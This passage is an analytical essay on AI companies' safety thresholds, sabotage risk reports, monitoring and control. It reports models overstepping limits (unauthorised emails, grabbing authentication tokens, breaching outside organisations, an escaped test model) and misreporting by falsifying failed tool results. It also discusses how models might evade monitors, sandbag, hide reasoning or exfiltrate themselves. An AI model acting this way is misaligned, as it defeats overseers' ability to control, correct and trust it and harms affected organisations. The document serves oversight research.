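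An alternative is to ask the people who work with the model. Anthropic did this, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the company's February Risk Report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In later polls, employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to the Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

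Anthropic responded in February by making less depend on its verdict about whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4. Crossing that level would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case about misalignment. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report to that standard for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the level. Opus 4.6 was the first such model. This approach was sensible because writing the report took less guesswork than proving it unnecessary. Anthropic could also now examine a model's tendencies without first deciding whether the model had crossed the level.

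In another post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi supported releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the set of safeguards Anthropic applied at the time, but warned that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

### How the sabotage report argues

Anthropic defines sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access, without human direction, to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition covers innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals. The company examined eight pathways. A model might do deliberately poor safety research, plant backdoors for its successors, poison their training data, copy itself out of the company or keep a hidden deployment running inside it. It might also sabotage research at other developers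 or decisions in governments.

The argument starts from what Anthropic would expect of Opus 4.6 before testing it. Opus 4.5 had been in wide use without showing signs of a dangerous goal, and Opus 4.6 resembled it in training and ability. Anthropic also believed its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code of each training environment and score the danger from 0 to 100. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rely on the comparison with Opus 4.5 for future models in general.

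The alignment assessment came next and combined simulated scenarios, interpretability work, outside testing and monitoring of real use. It found no evidence of a "dangerous coherent misaligned goal", one that the model would pursue across many situations while hiding it. But Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal use, and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to overeagerness to finish assigned work. That explanation is plausible, but a model that collects credentials still has them, whatever its motive.

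Anthropic then argued that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a dangerous goal from this assessment. Its main test of stealth was SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its assigned task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16% when the model could not reason first. Anthropic concluded that a model this skilled with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

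That conclusion holds for a model that keeps trying. If each attempt has an 18% chance of success, the chance that five independent attempts all succeed is about 1 in 5,300 (0.18 to the power of 5), but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The result is therefore much less reassuring if a single success could do lasting damage before overseers discovered a failed attempt. A failed attempt also does not always expose the model, since it may simply have botched the task. Anthropic said the test did not provide strong evidence. It had no confidence in a second test, of whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, because it had not managed to draw out the model's full ability.

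The last part of the argument concerned reasoning that overseers cannot see. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, so it claimed only that Opus 4.6 cannot work through a long chain of steps on a topic it leaves out of its written reasoning. When the company replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that the exact wording contained no hidden code. Meaningless filler text helped the model slightly, so it does some unseen computation, but Anthropic expected this to be too shallow for an elaborate plot.

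Anthropic had also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 planted quirks without human help. One of the three it missed was a form of passive underperformance on research, which is hard to tell from ordinary weakness and resembles the first of the eight pathways. In two other exercises, auditors identified all four subtly misaligned models and all three overt saboteurs. The tested models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and most had no special training in concealment.

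Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" after accounting for its monitoring and security. Much of the argument concerns whether the model would try to escape correction (p in the opening discussion) and whether it would succeed (q).

### The problem of recognisable tests

Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about being tested about as often as Opus 4.5 did. This had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on whether it cooperated with harmful requests. To address this, Anthropic suppressed internal features that might lead the model to believe it was in a test, and ran most of its important tests both with and without this intervention. It also based scenarios on real internal work, used the same system instructions and tools as its staff, and discarded simulated messages that looked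 unrealistic. Anthropic judged the problem "adequately managed at the current level of capability".

The UK AI Security Institute compared the same two models and found that recognition of tests rose while unprompted mentions of them fell, which casts some doubt on this judgement. Anthropic's data from ordinary use is better evidence in this respect, because there is no test to recognise. However, ordinary use rarely gives a model a clear opportunity for catastrophic sabotage, so the data shows little about what the model would do if it had one.

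### What METR made of the arguments

METR received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and advised readers to use its review of the earlier one because that covers the report as METR first received it. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the earlier review, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places.

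METR had a more substantial objection to Anthropic's separate argument about automated research. Its review of that part of the February Risk Report said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's findings in November later supported this objection.

### A threshold that counts access and subterfuge

Another threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bears more directly on whether AI can still be corrected. It covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and moderate capacities for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could, if directed to, carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global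 catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply in the near term mainly inside large AI companies, where models could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

Two of the four ingredients describe the company rather than the model. A developer could therefore cross this threshold without releasing anything new, by giving an existing agent wider permissions or no longer checking its work. Neither change would count towards the research threshold. Subterfuge directly affects whether people can notice misbehaviour.

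At this threshold, Anthropic recommends an argument against sabotage that may at first be simple and rely mostly on what the systems cannot do. As that becomes harder to maintain, the argument should draw on code review, access restrictions, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models have no propensity to deceive or sabotage. Leaving propensity out of the threshold itself is reasonable, since a threshold that required proof of bad intentions would probably come too late.

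One weakness of the policy is that it generally takes irreversible sabotage to mean sabotage that goes unnoticed, when some acts are irreversible even if people see them happen. If a model copied itself to servers outside the company, staff might learn of it within minutes and still be unable to recall the copies. The threshold also does not address how quickly a company could stop a system or work without it. Because it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily, it would probably not cover an agent like the one in the earlier table, which is good at finding stray passwords but too weak for anyone to rely on.

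### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

Claude Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff on 24 February 2026, the day the rewritten policy took effect. Before allowing this internal use, the company carried out a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review. It later restricted the model's release because of its hacking skill, although the policy did not require this. Anthropic still considered the misalignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It repeated that rating for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

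From then on, many verdicts were comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable at AI research to Claude Mythos 5, not close to replacing its research staff, and below the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It also rated Opus 5's misalignment risk very low, reasoning that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. Comparing models saves work and is reasonable when they are alike. But if the reference model's rating is wrong, the ratings based on it may be wrong too.

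This in effect happened within weeks. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, some of which had ended in breaches of outside organisations.

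The wording settles whether the ratings for Opus 5 and the September models use the same scale. They do, and "low" is the worse rating. But the change predates Opus 5.5, the second September model, and does not reflect a flaw peculiar to it. Anthropic had made the change in its August Risk Report, which dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 appear to be the same model with different safeguards, as their successors are. If so, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from a model that had not changed, because it had learned more about how its models behaved. (Anthropic also calls the risk from automated research "low" in the same card. That is a separate judgement, and it had not changed.)

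The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the steps of the August argument. Anthropic held that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. But if such misalignment did exist, the company considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on the models having no such misalignment. Among the limitations, Anthropic listed that evaluation awareness might be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than it believed. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

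Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. The company found the model's research ability equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, and still far from able to replace its research staff. Its internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on an automated audit that runs thousands of simulated scenarios, but the misalignment rating remained "low". Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, and noted that the tests still had limits. It was right not to restore the old rating because of the audit, since good behaviour in simulations does little to offset bad behaviour that has already occurred outside them.

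Outside testing of Opus 5.5 addressed only AI research. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments, a kind of work that Carlsmith expects to be hard to automate. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

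### How "no" became "yes" in seven weeks

METR was already partway through the larger investigation it reported on 5 November when Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose over this period. Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 times in the card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's was 1.9 times.

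According to Infobae, METR attributed the difference from the Haiku card to its inclusion of data from new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, had finished training between July and October. A series limited to released models lags behind what the company's researchers are using, so a system card, which is tied to a release, is not well suited to showing a change in the whole company's pace.

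METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. It thought the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, allowing for statistical noise and problems with the index. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI automates more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

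The 80% figure shows a difference between the Opus 5.5 card and the policy. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9, then AI alone has brought it to about 1.7. A company that required AI alone to double the pace would not see its threshold met until the overall pace reached 2.25, assuming AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling. By that standard, METR's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

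In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he also promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic made its declaration to the securities regulator five days after METR's report.

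Outsiders can check little of this. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has some force, but the redactions still prevent readers from judging for themselves how close the estimate is to the threshold.

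### Whether research automation and misalignment risk rise together

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the automation of research in finer steps than the threshold does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using Slack messages and other internal records. The share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and no area had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

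The next table sets Anthropic's verdicts on research beside its ratings of misalignment risk over the same period.

| Model (2026) | Research threshold | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Not crossed: could not do an entry-level researcher's job | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview | Not crossed | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Not crossed: no advance on the most capable model | Unchanged |
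| Opus 5 (July) | Not crossed: not close to replacing research staff | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not crossed: well below research staff | Low |
| Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Not crossed: no sustained doubling due to AI | Low |

Anthropic's verdict on the threshold stayed the same while Claude came to lead a quarter of the research and Anthropic's confidence in its models' behaviour fell. Anyone relying on the threshold as a sign of correctability would have had no warning of either change. The index and the misalignment rating both rose over the period, but this is only weak evidence of a connection, because the rating changed just twice and Anthropic attributed the larger change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. The two increases may share a cause, since models that can do long stretches of research unaided can probably do the same with hacking.

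The high-stakes threshold provides a more direct link. When Claude goes from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it, Anthropic relies on it more and probably gives it more access, and reliance and access are two of that threshold's four components. The index is therefore more useful for estimating how much damage an uncorrected model could do than for estimating how close recursive self-improvement is.

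Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August an automated monitor checked every action by the company's research and engineering agents on its most-used platform before it took effect. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A slower system reviewed the transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review. About 50 a week reached a human.

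By that count, people examined roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, and one in every one to two million overall. That could be enough if the automated reviewers choose well. But correctability depends on what the monitors missed, which the figures don't include. To estimate that, Anthropic would have to plant known misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how much of it reached a person. If the number of agents grew tenfold and human reviews stayed at 50 a week, the share of transcripts that people saw would fall to a tenth of its current level, but neither the research threshold nor the misalignment rating would necessarily change.

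## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For AI self-improvement, High means that a model greatly helps the company's researchers, and Critical means that AI research is fully automated. OpenAI's reason for the Critical level is closely related to whether AI can still be corrected. It fears that research could speed up until the company's oversight no longer caught new risks, including risks to human control of the AI itself.

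### An engineer for every researcher

A model reaches High if it improves on what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 by as much as giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. Because the definition is based on the model's effect on researchers, whether the same model reaches High might depend on how good a company's tools for using it are and how often its researchers use it.

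The fixed 2024 baseline keeps the standard from rising as researchers get used to better tools. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a series of small gains might never count as crossing the threshold. But OpenAI has to infer a model's effect, because nobody gave every researcher an engineer in 2024 and recorded the results. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then weighs the evidence and can ask for a deeper study.

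The first models OpenAI assessed under this version, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in any field. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first released model to reach High for self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged this threshold "not too high" because it considered models below it not frightening in this field.

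For High self-improvement, the specific safeguard is security controls. OpenAI must limit access to what each job requires, log that access, and have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure. These controls mainly guard against thieves and malicious employees, though they would also hamper a misbehaving agent if OpenAI applied them to agents as strictly as to staff. For High cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. It's odd that the self-improvement level lacks this requirement, since a model that does an engineer's work will probably do much of it inside the company. The gap may matter little, because a model that good at engineering is likely to reach High in cybersecurity too.

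OpenAI also expects that by High it will have made "significant progress" on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. High is the more important warning because OpenAI places Critical roughly where it thinks oversight may fail, which leaves little or no time to respond once a model reaches it. However, the expectation of progress appears in the framework's explanation of the risk, not among the required safeguards, so OpenAI could reach High well behind on this work and still meet the specific requirement.

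### Fully automated research

OpenAI gives two indicators for Critical, and either is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that one took twenty weeks in 2024.

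Five times the pace is a much higher threshold than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. In Anthropic's example, where a doubled pace means an 81-fold scaleup in a year, a fivefold pace would mean a scaleup of about 59,000-fold (9 to the power of 5). If computing power still grew only 3-fold, nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress would have to happen in one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't define a generation in these terms. But METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's pace, just under Anthropic's threshold, would be far below OpenAI's.

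At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, even if it hasn't put them into practice. However, a more general rule requires a Critical system to have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework leaves open whether "further development" means only work on that model or also work on its successors, including work the model does itself.

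Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. It kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security requirements, but allowed training and evaluations that already met them. On 1 September OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out the safeguards.

A similar response would be harder to justify for self-improvement. Isolating a model from the internet clearly reduces the danger that it will hack someone. But at a Critical level of self-improvement, OpenAI would need to show that its overseers could keep up with research moving five times as fast, and a few weeks seems unlikely to be enough for that. The company would also lose five weeks of progress at the 2024 rate for each week of delay, so managers would be under great pressure to declare the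 safeguards adequate.

### Oversight skills without a level of their own

OpenAI sets no High or Critical level for several abilities that affect whether an AI can be corrected more directly than research skill does. It puts them in "research categories", along with nuclear and radiological weapons. It promises to develop threat models and tests for these abilities and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The table lists the four that are relevant to correctability.

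| Research category | What it covers | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked field |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety or capability tests than under real conditions | Find a way to draw out the full ability, or assume a cautious upper bound |
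| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Make this a tracked field |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving people, colluding with monitoring models or planting flaws in safety code | Require safeguards that withstand the ability or tendency, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked field |

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it offers a plausible and measurable path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Research categories don't meet these criteria. Some are too poorly understood to measure, and others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards on everything else.

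The problem for correctability is in that second group. Whether a model's attempts to avoid correction succeed depends mostly on its ability to undermine safeguards, and OpenAI's category covers both that ability and the model's propensity to use it. Yet the main response applies only to a model that has reached High or Critical in weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement. A model below High in all three could be very good at deceiving its monitors without triggering any requirement from this part of the framework. The password-finding agent in the earlier table could be such a model.

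The response to sandbagging is better. If OpenAI suspects that a model is hiding an ability, it can assume the model is as capable as it could plausibly be, so a low score gives the model no advantage. This works for abilities because overestimating them is clearly safer than underestimating them. It helps less with tendencies, where assuming the worst would mean treating every model as hostile.

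An appendix to the framework describes ways OpenAI could test its oversight. Testers could train an agent to be as adversarial as possible and count how often monitors catch it. They could also run "canary evaluations", which check whether a model can get past weaker versions of the company's security controls, so that staff are warned before it can get past the real ones. These tests come much closer to measuring correctability than the definitions of High and Critical do, but OpenAI offers them only as examples and doesn't commit to any particular one.

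### Loss of control as a legal category

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the newer document defines the problem more directly. It describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (OpenAI, 2026). This is nearly the opposite of correctability, though it puts less emphasis on noticing that something is wrong.

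OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers. A Tier 1 model reliably completes well-defined coding tasks and can deceive only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model has about as much impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and people can no longer reliably tell through monitoring whether it is evading human control.

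These tiers include the stealth and situational awareness that the self-improvement levels leave out. But each tier combines those abilities with general skill, and OpenAI doesn't explain where it would put a model whose abilities are uneven. A model that was mediocre at engineering but could reliably hide its reasoning would fit Tier 1 by its work and Tier 2 by its stealth. The higher tier would be the sensible choice for judging whether the model can still be corrected.

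Tier 3 comes too late to be a warning, because its definition already includes the failure of monitoring. Tier 2 could be more useful if evaluators can recognise it. OpenAI notes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that it had, and the same caution would suit a model that might be evading the tests. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and withholds deployment if it is not, rather than following a fixed list of responses for each tier. The framework covers internal use in only some cases, and OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

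### The charge that Critical comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides when a model has reached it.

The objection about timing rests on the critic's estimate that roughly three years of progress would accumulate before the lagging indicator was met. The estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace of progress jumps from normal to five times normal and stays there. Six months at that pace is actually 30 months of normal progress, or two and a half years, and the result depends heavily on how long "several months" is.

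| Meaning of "several months" | Equivalent progress at the 2024 rate | Four-week generations completed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 |
| 7 months | 35 months | 7 |

At five times the 2024 rate, three years of progress would take slightly more than seven months, so the critic's estimate is a little too high under its own assumptions. It is probably too low for a more realistic path, because it leaves out progress made while the pace is rising to fivefold. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 rate over a year, that year would add another 36 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The critic also expects the pace to keep rising beyond fivefold.

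The number of model generations may matter more than the number of years. Even on the shortest reading in the table, OpenAI would have gone through three generations before the indicator was met. Each could have helped train and test the next, so a flaw in the first could have spread to its successors by then.

OpenAI's framework partly answers this objection. Its leading indicator, a superhuman researcher, could be met first, though the critic considers that too late as well. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and for work on safeguards to begin when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. The word "sustainably" might allow OpenAI to judge after one or two fast generations that the pace would last, although calling the indicator "lagging" suggests that OpenAI means to wait. These provisions help only if the company forecasts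 well and is willing to act on its forecasts.

### Who measures, and how well

The critic is right that OpenAI has not defined a generation or chosen a way to compare one release with another. A company could appear to cross the threshold early by counting a modest update as a generation, or late by counting only larger jumps. The leading indicator has no benchmark either. To show how poor the measurements are, the critic cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly the algorithms used in the first stage of training become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

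The critic goes too far in concluding from this that a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error. The ends of Epoch's interval differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a fivefold change should still be visible, even if a company could not tell whether the true figure was three or seven. This is the one advantage a high threshold has over Anthropic's doubling. METR's interval for Anthropic's pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. With the same proportional error, an estimate of 5 would have an interval of about 3.9 to 7.4, well above normal progress. A lower threshold would give more time to respond, but it would be harder to recognise when it had been crossed.

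The critic objects to self-certification because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without its participation, though the company's board can reverse a decision. The critic points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and sandbagging, but that its system card listed no external evaluator for self-improvement.

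OpenAI has since brought in more outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine matters such as alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models during training. ITPro does not describe any of them deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical for self-improvement, so the critic's complaint about the threshold still holds. But their work may reveal more about whether models can be corrected than an outside verdict on research skill would. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether models have tried to subvert oversight during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,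 had promised.

The critic also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it, and it must remain more protective than the rival. The clause is reasonable for misuse, because withholding help with a weapon achieves less if another company's model already provides it. But it makes little sense for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled system does not make OpenAI's own system safer, and a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger.

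### A red line at two months

The critic proposes replacing OpenAI's indicators with a single measure from METR, a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The critic estimates that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. Development would halt when a model's horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide whether it had.

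The critic hoped this would leave roughly two years to prepare, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months. In two years, the horizon would double almost seven times, growing about 116-fold. That would take it from half a day to two months only if a month is about 730 hours, counting every hour on the clock. If a month is about 167 working hours, models would cross the line in about 17 months. A precise red line would therefore need to specify which kind of month applies.

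The proposal would improve on OpenAI's wording by committing the company to a numerical threshold in advance and letting someone with no product to sell decide whether a model has crossed it. But evaluators would need tasks that take experts months, along with reliable records of how long people spend on them. A model could also deliberately fail some of the tasks to keep its time horizon below the threshold.

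Even a perfect measurement of a model's time horizon would show only its capability, not how well people can oversee it. Suppose one model has a three-month horizon and writes out its reasoning in a form that overseers can check, while another has a two-week horizon and can hide sabotage from them. The proposal would halt work on the first and not the second. It might still be worth adopting as a precaution, since longer tasks give a model more opportunities to do harm between human checks. But a company could not use the horizon to decide when to resume work, because better oversight does not shorten a model's horizon. The critic recognises part of this problem and calls for more work on what would count as adequate safeguards.

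Commenters on the post mainly debated whether the line was strict enough. One wanted development to stop immediately, arguing that each new model makes a later pause harder. The critic agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future limit would be more politically acceptable.

### The promised rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after the Astra finding and after OpenAI models under test breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to combine its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment.

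The existing framework is weaker during training, because at High it requires most safeguards only before deployment. It also depends on OpenAI judging capability correctly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a company decides how closely to monitor a model based on its estimated capability, an underestimate also weakens the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

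OpenAI had already begun to change its practice. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (small unit of text) it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. The rule on pausing could help a good deal with correction, because staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes must stop the agent rather than let it keep working while they investigate further.

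OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the system card for GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical levels. So the April 2025 definitions for self-improvement still seem to apply. OpenAI expected in the April 2025 framework to update it before any model reached Critical in any field, but Astra apparently reached Critical in cybersecurity before the update.

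OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case and was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would apply whether or not a model had crossed a research threshold, and it would make OpenAI examine the model while training could still change it.

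On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds for the industry. Developers would track progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. A developer would have to meet criteria focused on monitorability to go beyond the first threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

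This design handles correctability better than the existing levels do. Developers must stop for an assessment when a model reaches a certain capability, and may continue only if they can monitor it well enough. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations as the trigger. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, because training can make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Monitorability covers only part of correction, since staff might see exactly what a system was doing and still be unable to stop it or work without it. OpenAI has not yet proposed a number for the first threshold or a minimum standard of monitorability for passing it.

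## GPT-6.2 Astra, the first released model rated High

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, meaning that the model helps the company's researchers about as much as giving each of them a mid-career engineer would. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that Sol fell below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains the ratings and also covers how the models behave and how well monitors can follow them, so readers can directly compare a research threshold with evidence about correctability.

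GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model rated High, but an earlier internal model could have reached that level without appearing in a public card. OpenAI's staff had also been using both models before release. Since the level concerns work inside the company, the release date is a poor guide to when OpenAI began to get that much help.

### The tests behind the rating

thezvi lists five tests of research skill that OpenAI ran. Two belong to what the company calls the Initial Stage. In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out why they failed. In KernelGen 1P, it has to write a kernel, a small program for a single calculation, that gives the same output as a reference version but runs faster on an OpenAI chip.

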